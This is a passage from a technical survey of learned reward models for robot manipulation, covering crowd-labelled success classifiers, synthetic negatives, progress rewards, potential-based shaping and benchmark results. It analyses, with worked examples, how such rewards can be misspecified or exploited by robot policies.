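Later projects have used a reward model learned from crowd labels to label more data. *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* used 80,000 robot demonstrations, only 3.5% of which had crowd-sourced descriptions. It adapted CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, to the labelled demonstrations and used it to choose descriptions for the rest. It then trained policies by imitation, so the adapted model's scores affected the robot only through its training data. In more than 1,300 real-world trials, the policies could carry out 60 instructions absent from the original dataset.

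Large pretrained models are now also used in place of the classifier to judge robot behaviour, and Liang and colleagues cover 114 methods that use them this way. Many of these methods can assess new tasks without new labels for each scene, unlike a small classifier trained on data from one desk.

*Large Reward Models* (2026) keeps some of LOReL's design. It adapts a vision-language model to decide which of two frames from an episode is closer to completing the task. The model can also receive the episode's first image as a reference point, like s₀ in LOReL. Training shuffles the order of the two frames so that the model can't succeed by always choosing the second one. LOReL's reversed pairs served a similar purpose. The newer model also writes a short comparison of the frames before choosing between them.

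The planner still draws action sequences, predicts their results and refines the best, but newer systems mostly predict latent vectors, which is far faster than generating images. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) compares the two approaches on one graphics processor. Its latent model took 16 seconds to choose an action, evaluating 800 action sequences in each of 10 rounds, or 2 milliseconds per sequence. A video-generating model took 4 minutes to evaluate 80 sequences per round, or 300 milliseconds per sequence.

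Despite this progress, many planners of this kind have returned to goal images. V-JEPA 2 requires them and leaves language to future work. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) lists the same limitation and adds that a goal image may contain information that would be unavailable when the robot is in use. For instance, a picture of the finished desk shows exactly where the mug will end up, which a user may not have decided.

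Two recent systems return to language instructions without LOReL's separate classifier. *Grounded World Model* (2026) predicts in the latent space of a model that already matches videos with text, so the planner can compare a predicted future directly with the instruction, and the dynamics model needs no language labels. In *Semantic World Models*, Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train a vision-language model to answer questions about what will be true after a sequence of actions, rather than to predict images. For the desk, the planner could query the model on whether the left drawer will be shut and choose the actions for which "yes" is most probable.

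## How labels and negative examples decide what a learned reward means

When a person tells LOReL to "open the drawer", the command selects a reward, but what counts as an open drawer depends on which recordings other people described that way and which ones the training program used as counterexamples. Learning a reward from labels therefore moves most of the task specification from the user's command into a dataset that the user has probably never seen.

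### The score as a ratio

For a classifier like LOReL's, a short calculation gives the score that training aims at. Fix one instruction and let x be an outcome, meaning a pair of first and last images. Let p be the density of x among the positive examples for that instruction (roughly, how often x occurs there) and q its density among the negatives. If a batch contains as many positives as negatives, the cross-entropy loss from x is proportional to

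−p log R − q log(1 − R)

where R is the score that the classifier gives x. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which is where p/R = q/(1 − R). Solving for R gives

R = p / (p + q)

A real classifier only approximates this, since it has limited data and a limited network.

Suppose the instruction is "open the drawer" and the examples differ only in whether the drawer ends up open. A few labels are wrong, so it ends up open in only 90% of the positive examples. It also ends up open in 10% of the negative ones. An open drawer then scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90, and a shut one scores 0.10.

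The negatives are recordings with a different label, but two different labels can describe the same event. If a quarter of the negatives have labels such as "pull the drawer out", and 90% of those show an open drawer, the share of open drawers among all negatives rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The score for an open drawer then falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

This happens in real data. The 6,000 crowd-sourced labels that Nair and colleagues collected contain 1,699 different instructions, including both "open the top left drawer" and "pull the drawer out", and their program treats differently worded instructions as different tasks. They accept that this produces some false negatives and report that the reward works anyway. The formula suggests that it works because LOReL's planner needs only the ranking, and in the example an open drawer still ranks far above a shut one, which now scores about 0.13.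 But a robot that stopped only when the score passed 0.8 would never stop, because even an open drawer no longer scores that high.

False negatives do more damage when they affect some good outcomes more than others. Suppose people have many phrases for opening a drawer all the way but only one for opening it halfway. Fully open drawers might then make up 60% of the positives and 30% of the negatives, which gives them a score of 0.67. Half-open drawers might make up 30% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, which gives them a score of 0.86. A planner maximizing this score would leave the drawer half open, even though no annotator expressed that preference.

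### Things that always occur together

The formula gives no score for outcomes that never occur in the data, because p and q are both zero. Suppose the arm is at the handle in every recording that ends with an open drawer and somewhere else in every recording that ends with a shut one. A classifier that responds only to the drawer then has the same training loss as one that responds only to the arm. But an arm at the handle of a shut drawer scores 0.10 with the first classifier and 0.90 with the second. With the second, the planner can get a high reward by moving the gripper to the handle and waiting there.

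It helps to add recordings in which the arm reaches the handle but fails to open the drawer, as long as they are used as negatives. If such scenes make up 20% of the negatives and 1% of the positives, hovering scores about 0.05. More recordings of the existing kind won't help.

LOReL's results on the real robot fit this account. Here they are task by task, with and without the reversed negatives, in which the first and last images trade places:

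| Task (10 attempts each) | Without reversed negatives | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the cabinet | 80% | 80% |
| Reaching the marker | 70% | 70% |
| Moving the stapler | 0% | 50% |
| Opening the right drawer | 0% | 40% |
| Opening the left drawer | 30% | 90% |

Without the reversed negatives, the robot still reached objects as well as before but was much worse at changing them. One would expect this from a reward for getting close to the right object. Nair and colleagues likewise conclude that these negatives keep the classifier from overfitting to objects. The stapler result is a little odd, because the reversed negatives seem to have helped even though most of them are wrongly labeled for that task. A stapler that moves from left to right also moves when the images are swapped.

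### What a hindsight label records

The crowd workers who labelled LOReL's recordings had to write their descriptions as commands. Their replies include "Rub drawer handle", "touch the tabletop" and "Hit the rack with the marker". These have the grammar of commands, but it's hard to imagine anyone wanting a robot to do them.

People write hindsight labels after watching something happen, and they report the part they noticed. The labels are good evidence of how people describe a change, but much weaker evidence of what they would want if they used the same words as a request. Someone who gives an instruction has a result in mind and would object to many others, and a hindsight label contains almost no information about which results people would object to.

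Suppose the arm knocks the stapler off the desk in 10% of all recordings, whether or not the drawer opens, and annotators never mention it. An open drawer with the stapler on the floor then makes up 9% of the positives and 1% of the negatives. Its score is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.90, the same as for an open drawer with the stapler in place, so the classifier has learned to ignore the stapler. That is useful when the stapler has only shifted a little, but the labels don't distinguish a small shift from a fall.

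Annotators for DIAL, the method in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, saw only the first and last frames of each recording and wrote how someone should command a robot to get from one to the other. The labels therefore contain no information about how the robot did the task, which the paper lists as a limitation.

Hindsight labels can also add detail that the original commands lack. The operators who recorded DIAL's demonstrations followed 551 fixed commands like "pick apple", but an annotator looking at the result may write which apple it was. A policy trained on the operators' commands alone succeeded at 33.8% of new instructions, and adding the recordings with hindsight labels raised this to 42.5%. The difference is about seven successes in 80 trials, so it could be due to chance.

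### Unclear videos and disagreement

Good measurements of how often annotators disagree about robot videos are hard to find, but many videos seem difficult to label. Nair and colleagues had to drop recordings that annotators said they could not understand. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person judged 200 videos that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded in 65 of them. Because only one person labelled the videos, we don't know how often two people would have disagreed about the other 135.

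The camera view is part of the problem. Liang and colleagues labelled 1,117 videos of robots running learned policies and found that more than a third of the single camera views don't fully show whether the task was done. None of the 27 evaluators they tested had a way to report that the view was insufficient.

The usual response is to discard unclear cases. Chen trained a success classifier partly on labels from other AI models, and kept a video only if the models' average confidence in success was at least 90% or at most 10%. This makes the labels cleaner, but a classifier trained only on clear cases has no examples of how to treat unclear ones. Chen's classifier was 93.3% accurate on the shared videos, but that figure also covers only the 135 clear ones.

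Chen's results also show how much a learned judgement can depend on where the labels came from. Training raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures) from 88.1% to 95.2% on the type of arm that supplied some of the training data. On videos from labs and robots absent from the robot training data, balanced accuracy was 79.4% before training and 78.2% after.

### Labels written by a model

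DIAL used an adapted version of CLIP to extend 5,600 human labels, two for each of 2,800 demonstrations, across its dataset of 80,000. The model compared each demonstration's first and last frames with 18,719 candidate sentences, some from the annotators and the rest proposed by a language model. DIAL then kept either a fixed number of the best matches or every match above a confidence threshold. People checked a sample of the results, and the researchers trained a policy on each version of the dataset.

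| Sentences kept for each recording | Labelled examples | Labels that were accurate | Policy success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10 | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Best 3 | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| Best 1 | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Confidence of at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Confidence of at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Confidence of at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

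In DIAL, adding more labels made the policy worse when the extra labels were less accurate. Still, the policy tolerated errors surprisingly well, since nearly a third of the labels in the best version were wrong. Scattered errors probably matter less than consistent ones. A label applied to recordings at random raises p in the ratio a little for every outcome, whereas a model that regularly calls a half-open drawer "open" raises p for that one wrong outcome. DIAL trained its policies by imitation, so its results don't show how much label noise a reward model would tolerate.

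### Negatives from the policy's own attempts

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) introduced AGILE, a method that trains a policy and a reward model together. They tested it in a grid world where an agent picks up and moves coloured blocks. The positive examples are instructions paired with pictures of the finished arrangement, from a fixed dataset. The negative examples are scenes the policy produced when given the instruction, whether or not they satisfy it. The policy earns a reward of 1 whenever the reward model's score is above 0.5.

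These negatives are useful because they change as the policy changes. If a policy learned to hover at a drawer handle, hovering would soon be common among the negatives and would score lower. But once the policy gets good, its successes also become negatives. When its scenes look just like the ones in the dataset, p equals q, every score is 0.5, and the reward disappears. Bahdanau and colleagues saw performance deteriorate after 100 to 200 million training steps when they used too many of the policy's scenes as negatives.

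Their fix is to rank the policy's recent scenes by score and discard the highest, assuming that these are successes. Keeping only the lowest 25% worked best. The policy then completed 99.5% of its tasks, against 99.9% for the best policy trained on a hand-programmed reward. However, if the reward model gives a wrong scene a high score, that scene is discarded along with the successes, and the model doesn't learn from it.

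The experiment also shows how a dataset can define what an instruction means. An instruction to put a red circle above a blue square doesn't specify how far above. The researchers decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that it meant the very next cell, and the reward model had to learn this from the examples. With 8,000 examples the policy reached 60%, and the best results took more than 100,000, even with simple pictures and no labelling errors.

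### Failures made from successes

Large collections of robot demonstrations contain few failures, so a reward model trained on them has little to compare success with. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made failures out of the successes in two ways:

- **Counterfactual instructions.** The video stays the same and the instruction changes. One model describes the video and plans commands that it would fulfil only partly or not at all. A second model writes the commands, and the first checks them. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit and "clean the pot on the stove" earns none.
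- **Clipped episodes.** The instruction stays the same and the video stops early.

The planning prompt has a model rule out commands that the original task already entails. That should prevent most of the false negatives that LOReL gets from paraphrases.

Each example has a grade from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress but with a major requirement or several requirements missed, a 4 means one minor requirement missed, and a 5 means complete success. The prompt restricts grading to the final state. It also defines what counts as minor, including small placement errors and failing to let go of the object at the end, and a user who cares exactly where the mug stands can't change that definition.

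Lee and colleagues trained two models on 45,072 examples. Most came from demonstrations, but 7,337 came from RoboArena, a collection of human-scored real policy trials, many of them unsuccessful. The test set has 2,831 videos, and a person checked every grade. The table gives the average error in grades.

| Model | All test videos | RoboArena videos only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
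| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, from which RoboReward 8B started | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| RoboReward 4B, no clipped episodes | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| RoboReward 4B, no synthetic negatives at all | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Removing the synthetic negatives greatly hurt performance overall but did not hurt it on the RoboArena videos, where the failures are real. Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from a single type of robot are too narrow and that the synthetic ones add breadth. This is plausible, but the failures in the other test videos come from the same procedure as the training data, so some of the gain could come from learning what that procedure's failures look like. The human check doesn't rule this out, because it ensures only that the grades are right and not that the failures are typical.

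General-purpose models have also improved since then. In later tests by Liang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol's final scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how fully each attempt completed its task, compared with 0.31 for RoboReward 4B.

Lee and colleagues also used the larger model as the reward for reinforcement learning on a real WidowX arm, on two tasks that were new to the model. They compared its rewards with those of a person who rewarded each success.

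| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before this training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. The improvement over the starting policy is too large to be chance. The shortfall against the person is five trials on one task and two on the other, so its size is uncertain. In simulation, reward models with smaller errors on recorded videos generally trained better policies (a correlation of 0.83), but a policy could still find and exploit the mistakes that remain in a model with a small error.

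### When the wording changes the reward

A reward model that has learned what an instruction means should give a video the same score when the instruction is paraphrased. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,390 recordings from real robots and 21,673 checked paraphrases, about nine per recording. Some paraphrases changed single words, some changed the sentence structure, and some replaced an action with its intended result.

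Instability was widespread and severe among vision-language models used as reward models. A new wording could change a model's judgment of the same robot behavior from failure to success. The instability grew as the wording moved further from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Models trained specifically as reward models on robot recordings were substantially more stable.

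A reward model that handles a paraphrased instruction incorrectly can mis-score every attempt in a training run, while the same mistake in a policy makes one attempt fail. The reward model's mistake may also go unnoticed, because the scores look normal.

One remedy is to train the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, as Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues did for text reward models in *reWordBench*. This roughly halved the accuracy lost to altered inputs on one set of difficult chat examples. By contrast, when a mismatched negative in LOReL uses a paraphrase of the original label, it trains the classifier to score the two phrasings differently.

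Automatically rewording labels can also introduce errors, because a dictionary synonym may not fit the scene in front of the robot. In DIAL, replacing words in the labels with listed synonyms, without checking them against the images, lowered policy success from 42.5% to 27.5%. Rewriting whole instructions with a language model lowered it to 30.0%.

### Failures that the negatives leave out

Liang and colleagues point out that a success classifier can reject only the kinds of failure that its negatives cover. Each way of making negatives has a characteristic gap:

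| Negative | What it teaches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recording played backwards | Undoing the task scores lower | A dropped mug, which falls in a video that runs forwards |
| Recording cut short | Stopping early scores lower | An attempt that runs to the end and goes wrong |
| Instruction for another task | The video has to match the task | The right task with one detail wrong |
| The policy's own attempts | The current policy's mistakes score lower | Mistakes that the policy has not made yet |

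Cutting a recording short can also produce a false negative. Chen notes that the shortened video may show a successful attempt at a shorter instruction, and gives synthetic negatives half the normal weight in training. Liang and colleagues say that synthetic failures underrepresent the subtle quality and safety problems found in real ones.

Misplaced objects are an especially difficult case. A counterfactual instruction can cover them, as with the pepper and the shelf, but RoboReward gives that outcome partial credit because the robot did move the pepper. A user who finds their mug in the wrong drawer may not consider that a partial success.

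Liang and colleagues examined failed attempts in which the robot made the right motions without effect, or used the wrong object or destination. Three of the specialised evaluators, VLAC-Cut, TOPReward and VLAC-8B, gave at least half of these failures a final score as high as a typical complete success. Robometer, which was trained on more than a million recordings that include failed attempts, did this for only a few. RoboReward was useful for sorting finished attempts, because the tenth it ranked highest contained about twice the usual share of full successes.

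The general-purpose models were much better at lowering their scores after the robot dropped something than after it put something in the wrong place. After wrong placements, they lowered their scores barely more often than at any other moment. A dropped mug looks like a setback whatever the task, but a mug placed neatly in the wrong drawer looks like progress unless the evaluator checks which drawer the person asked for.

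## Progress rewards: making the signal dense and the assumption this requires

A success classifier such as LOReL's can give a sparse reward, because the task isn't done yet for most of an attempt. If the task is to open the left drawer, a good classifier gives a probability of success close to zero when the arm is across the desk, when the gripper is on the handle, and when the drawer is a third of the way out. Using that probability as the reward instead of a yes or no therefore hardly helps, and making the classifier more accurate can make the reward sparser.

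In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 20 simulated tasks with five demonstrations each, then let it practise eight new tasks for 100,000 steps. With only a bonus for success, the policy almost never succeeded. When they added a progress reward, a learned score of how far the task has advanced, its success rate rose to 79% (the average of the middle half of the results).

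The gap was much smaller in the simulated tests in *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), where a sparse reward led to 79.9% success and a progress reward to 81.0%. The progress reward mainly sped up learning, as the robot needed 395 attempts instead of 560 to get most of the way to its final success rate. On real robots the figures were 68.0% and 95.2%, but the sparse-reward system was a separately published method, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

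### Comparing the image with the sentence

The simplest progress reward requires no training on robot data. A frozen model such as CLIP turns the current camera image and the instruction into vectors, and the reward is the similarity between them. This assumes that the image matches the instruction more closely as the task advances. But CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and that training does not ensure that a half-open drawer scores halfway between a shut one and an open one. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues regard such scores as a rough guide to meaning that often needs rescaling or a threshold before a robot can use it.

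ReWiND tested LIV, a model that scores images against text in this way and was pretrained on videos of people in kitchens. On recordings of successful attempts at 17 new simulated tasks, LIV's scores had a correlation of −0.03 with time, so they did not rise as the robot worked. Further training on 100 demonstrations from the same simulator raised the correlation to 0.55.

### Time as the label

Most trained progress models get their labels from the order of frames in successful demonstrations. If a demonstration has T frames, the label for frame t is t/T. The model learns to predict this label from the instruction and the frames so far. VIP used frame order in a similar way with goal images. Some other methods learn only which of two frames comes later.

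Progress rewards all assume that later steps in an attempt are closer to completing the task. This is roughly true of a good demonstration, though progress is rarely steady. Zhang and colleagues' survey gives the example of careful alignment, which can take a long time, during which the score should hardly change. The assumption can be badly wrong for failed attempts, which make up most of a robot's attempts early in reinforcement learning.

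Suppose the desk slopes a little. The arm opens the drawer 20 cm and lets go, and the drawer slides shut while the arm returns to its resting position. The recording lasts 10 seconds. One score is the elapsed time divided by 10 seconds, and the other is the drawer's opening divided by 20 cm.

| Second | What has happened | Time-based score | Drawer-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The gripper has reached the handle | 0.2 | 0 |
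| 4 | The drawer is half open | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | The drawer is fully open, and the gripper lets go | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | The drawer has slid back to 8 cm | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | The drawer is shut | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | The arm is back in its resting position | 1.0 | 0 |

The time-based score ends at its maximum with the drawer shut. It also rises by 0.1 every second whatever the arm does, so an arm that never moved would earn just as much. This reward is dense, but a learning algorithm can't use it to tell better actions from worse ones. The drawer-based score rises and falls with the result the person wanted. But it gives the arm no credit for reaching the handle, so an untrained robot might never get its first reward.

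The score from a model trained on t/T depends on which visible changes the model has associated with the labels. In successful demonstrations, the drawer comes out and then the arm withdraws. If the drawer instead slides back as the arm withdraws, a model that relies on the drawer would lower its score, while one that relies on the arm would keep raising it.

The model may also learn to count frames. Networks that process a sequence usually receive each frame's position in it, which makes t/T easy to guess. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues supplied every position, the scores on successful recordings of new tasks followed time more closely (a rank correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.79). But the model became worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts (0.71 instead of 0.82). They therefore marked only the first frame's position, although a test on successful demonstrations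 alone would have favoured supplying every position.

### Shuffled frames

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, hide the order of the frames instead. Their method, GVL, shuffles 30 frames from a recording and gives them to a general-purpose vision-language model with the task description. The model estimates what percentage of the task is complete in each frame. It also receives the first frame as a starting point, because many recordings would look just as plausible played backwards.

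When the frames were in their original order, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave steadily rising percentages to both good and bad attempts. Shuffling the frames made it compare what they show. In the recording of the sloping desk, for example, the last frame shows the drawer shut, much like the first, so it should get a low score even though it comes last.

Ma and colleagues also introduced value-order correlation (VOC), which measures how well the scores put a recording's frames back in order, with 1 meaning a perfect order. On RT-1, the collection of kitchen recordings, GVL averaged 0.74. When the model scored each frame without seeing the others, the average was −0.08.

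GVL can also use a low VOC to detect failure, on the grounds that a failed attempt has no clear order to recover. In simulated two-armed tasks where about half the attempts succeeded, this method classified 71% of attempts correctly. But a low VOC can have other causes. DROID, a large collection of household recordings, had an average VOC of −0.01, and many of its low-scoring recordings had camera angles that hid the arm or the objects. Tasks such as stirring may also have no unique order to recover.

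Shuffling removes an easy way to guess the time, but GVL still defines progress in a good demonstration as t/T.

### Rewound videos

ReWiND adds training examples in which progress falls. It cuts a successful demonstration at a random frame, then plays some of the earlier frames in reverse. If a 10-frame recording of a drawer opening runs to frame 6 and then rewinds by three frames, the labels are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. ReWiND also pairs recordings with instructions for other tasks and labels every frame in these mismatched pairs 0.

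The trained model takes the instruction and the frames so far and outputs a progress score. Without rewinding, its rank correlation on failed, nearly successful and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

Like LOReL's use of reversed pairs, the method assumes that real setbacks look like successes in reverse. On the sloping desk they don't, because the drawer shuts without the gripper touching it.

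### Signed comparisons

Robo-Dopamine learns to judge changes directly. Its model receives the instruction, pictures of the start and the goal, and a "before" and an "after" view, each from several cameras. It outputs a signed number called a hop. If Φ is progress on a scale from 0 to 1, the hop from state p to state q is

H = (Φ(q) − Φ(p)) / (1 − Φ(p)) for a step forward

H = (Φ(q) − Φ(p)) / Φ(p) for a step back

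A forward hop is a fraction of the distance left, and a backward hop is a fraction of the progress already made. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 is a hop of +0.5, and moving from 0.5 to 0.25 is a hop of −0.5. The software can therefore chain hops without total progress going below 0 or above 1.

The labels depend less on elapsed time than t/T does. People mark the key moments that divide each demonstration into steps, and each step counts as an equal share of progress, so ten seconds of careful insertion can count as much as two seconds of reaching. Within a step, progress still rises with time.

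Small errors accumulate when Robo-Dopamine chains many hops, so it averages the chained estimate with one measured from the start and one measured back from the goal. Using only one of the three estimates lowered the policy's success rate on three real tasks from 85.0% to between 62.5% and 70.0%. Robo-Dopamine also adapts the reward model to each new task using one demonstration, and without this adaptation the success rate was 63.2%.

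### Progress, success and preference together

A failed attempt has no obvious t/T label, since its last frame may be no closer to the goal than its first. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, use such attempts anyway by having the model compare them with better ones. Robometer takes an instruction and one or two videos. It gives a progress score and a success estimate for each sampled frame of the first video and, if there is a second, estimates which did the task better. Its training uses three kinds of pair:

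- **A demonstration and a worse attempt at the same task.** The demonstration is the better one. If the other attempt has no progress label, the model learns from it only through this comparison.
- **Videos of two different tasks.** The video that matches the instruction is the better one, and the other gets a progress label of 0 throughout.
- **A video and a partly rewound copy.** The original is the better one, and the copy's progress labels fall during the rewound part.

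Demonstrations get the usual t/T labels for progress. The success label is 0 for every frame except the last, so this output alone would be as sparse as an ordinary success classifier. The training loss is the sum of the errors on all three outputs. Both videos in a pair have the same number of sampled frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested each version on new scenes. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the final scores ranked attempts at the same task. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a ranking no better than chance.

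| Training | VOC on successful videos | Kendall's τ on attempts of mixed quality |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The comparisons and failed attempts doubled the ranking score but barely changed VOC. Time labels are evidently enough to make scores rise during a success, but they help much less in telling a success from a failure.

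Robometer cannot measure contact forces or the firmness of a grip, so it may miss a problem until something visibly slips. It also samples only a few frames from each video, which can leave out an important earlier event in a long task.

### Adding progress to the reward

Even an accurate progress score can produce the wrong behaviour if engineers add it to the reward carelessly. The safe method is the potential-based shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell analysed, with progress as the potential:

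reward = task reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its value. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The terms in between cancel. Over a long enough run, the first term on the right approaches zero, leaving −Φ₀. Because −Φ₀ depends only on the starting state, the bonus changes every policy's total by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

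This requires the shaping term and the learning algorithm to use the same γ. If episodes can end early, the designer also has to set Φ to 0 at the end, or the robot keeps a bonus that depends on where it stopped. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, not whether the robot will find that policy or find it sooner. If Φ were the time-based score, the bonus would be the same for every action and wouldn't help.

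Tan and colleagues show why two simpler rewards lack this guarantee when γ is below 1. Suppose a drawer is 90% open and sticks. One hard pull has a 50% chance of opening it fully, and otherwise the drawer jams shut for good. The task reward is a single point for a fully open drawer, γ is 0.99, and the episode never ends. The table gives the expected discounted total from this moment on.

| Reward | Hold the drawer at 90% | Pull hard |
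|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Task reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Change in progress only, Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0 | −0.4 |
| Task reward plus Φ(s′) at every step | 90 | 50.5 |

Potential-based shaping lowers both totals by 0.9, so pulling remains the better choice by the same margin. With either of the last two rewards, the robot gets more reward by holding the drawer partly open forever than by finishing the task.

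Robo-Dopamine's robots behaved much like this. Without potential-based shaping, they tended to reach a nearly finished state and stop there, and average success on the three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%.

ReWiND rewards the robot with the raw progress score at every step, adds a bonus for success, and ends the episode when the robot succeeds. A robot that finishes gives up the progress scores it could have collected by waiting, so the bonus has to be large enough to make up for them. ReWiND's 79% success rate shows that this can work in practice, but no theorem guarantees it.

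Robo-Dopamine also guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy for its task reward, and that reward comes from the same learned progress score. The software counts the task as complete once estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the model assigns 0.95 to a drawer that is still partly shut, the best policy under this reward is to leave it partly shut.

### RRM-Bench-1K

The 1,117 robot videos that Liang and colleagues labelled form RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark from November 2026 that separates progress from its usual signs. The videos cover 52 tasks. People marked when each part of a task was completed, attempted without success or undone. A program turned these marks into a task-state score, which falls when the robot loses something it had achieved, like the drawer-based score above. Four suites of videos cover the difficult cases:

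- The robot makes the right motion without the intended effect.
- It uses the wrong object or destination, or breaks another condition of the task.
- It achieves something and then loses it.
- The camera doesn't show the decisive part of the scene.

The 27 evaluators included Robometer, RoboReward, several versions of Robo-Dopamine, and general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol. Their final scores were often good enough to rank whole attempts. In the 28 tasks where some attempts completed more than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. All of the attempts in Robometer's top-ranked tenth were fully successful, compared with 47% of attempts overall.

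The scores during an attempt were much less reliable. The benchmark checks whether a score moves in the right direction whenever the task state changes from one second to the next. Of the 17,381 changes, 1,702 were falls. Always answering "rising" did better than half of the 18 specialised single-camera evaluators, even on a measure that gives rises and falls equal weight.

Only 66 of the falls followed the loss of something the robot had achieved. The largest version of Robo-Dopamine detected 68% of these, Robometer 55%, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. Robo-Dopamine's 68% is less impressive than it looks, because it predicted a fall about a third of the time anyway, compared with about 15% for Robometer. The 66 falls come from just seven attempts, so the percentages could easily change with more data.

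Another 54 falls followed a placement at the wrong destination, an error that general-purpose models tend to miss. These models detected 4–35% of the 54 falls when they compared two frames at a time and 0–6% when they scored a whole sequence. Those detection rates were at most four percentage points above the models' usual rate of predicting a fall, whereas their rates after a drop or a failed release were 10 to 36 points above it. Robometer did better on wrong destinations, at 19 points above its usual rate, but no specialised evaluator detected more than half of these falls.

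Liang and colleagues conclude that scores given during an attempt follow its general course more closely than the task state. They separately analyzed 131 attempts that lost progress or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score correlated more with elapsed time than with the task state in most of these attempts. The typical difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for any evaluator, so this is a slight tendency, and the scores still carry some information about the task.

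The result is a stronger objection to VOC, which many earlier papers used to show that their rewards work. A clock that never receives the video gets a perfect VOC of 1.000, higher than any evaluator's. RoboReward had one of the highest VOCs among the specialised models, at 0.807, but was the worst of them at detecting falls.

Some evaluators' scores also depended too little on how much the instruction required. The benchmark includes moments when a narrower version of a task is complete but the full task isn't, as when one of two mugs is in the drawer. General-purpose models scoring whole sequences correctly gave the narrower instruction the higher score in 68–90% of these comparisons, while the Robo-Dopamine models did so in only 29–38%.

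Hiding the decisive part of the scene made 24 of 26 evaluators less accurate. In 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress in 55–99% of their frame comparisons, partly because the prompt required them to answer either "closer" or "further". When the same models scored whole sequences and could repeat a number, they kept their scores nearly constant. This is sensible when the view is uninformative, but the scores look the same as those for a robot making no progress.

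More cameras can supply the missing evidence. On attempts filmed by three cameras, every version of Robo-Dopamine performed better with all three views than with one. Part of that gain probably comes from using the model as intended, because the single-camera test had to fill all three of the model's image inputs with the same view.

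## Order, manner and side effects: what an end state cannot define

Extra cameras can show whether the drawer ended up shut, but some instructions are about how the robot shuts it. So far "outcome" has meant an end state, but for these instructions it has to mean the whole execution, from the first image to the last.

Let R(s₀, s_T, l) be any reward computed from the first image, the last image and the instruction l. Suppose the arm shuts the drawer gently in one execution and slams it in another, and the two executions share their first and last images. The inputs are then identical, so the score is too:

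R(gentle) = R(s₀, s_T, "close the drawer gently") = R(slam)

A reward function that receives only the initial and final states can't distinguish executions that differ only in between, even with more labels or a larger network. An arm that follows the instruction "move in a circle slowly" finishes where it started, so it gets the same score as an arm that never moves. A single goal image has the same limit when the score depends only on the final view and the goal. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that LOReL can't capture tasks that depend on the path.

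The argument applies only if both executions end with the same images. If the slam tips over a mug on top of the desk, the last image shows it. Adding up scores from each step doesn't help specify "gently". A reward of one point for every step with the drawer shut gives slamming a higher total, because the drawer is shut sooner.

### What a Markov reward can express

Most reinforcement learning scores every step instead of only the end. A Markov reward R(s, a, s′) depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The robot maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards. Such a reward can specify "gently", because a designer can subtract a point for every step in which the drawer moves more than a centimetre. It isn't enough when the right action depends on an earlier action that the state doesn't record.

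Suppose the arm wipes the left half of the desk and then the right, and can wipe each clockwise or anticlockwise. The person wants both halves wiped in the same direction and doesn't mind which. Let L and R be the rewards for the left and right halves, with c for clockwise and a for anticlockwise.

- The two acceptable policies earn L_c + R_c and L_a + R_a.
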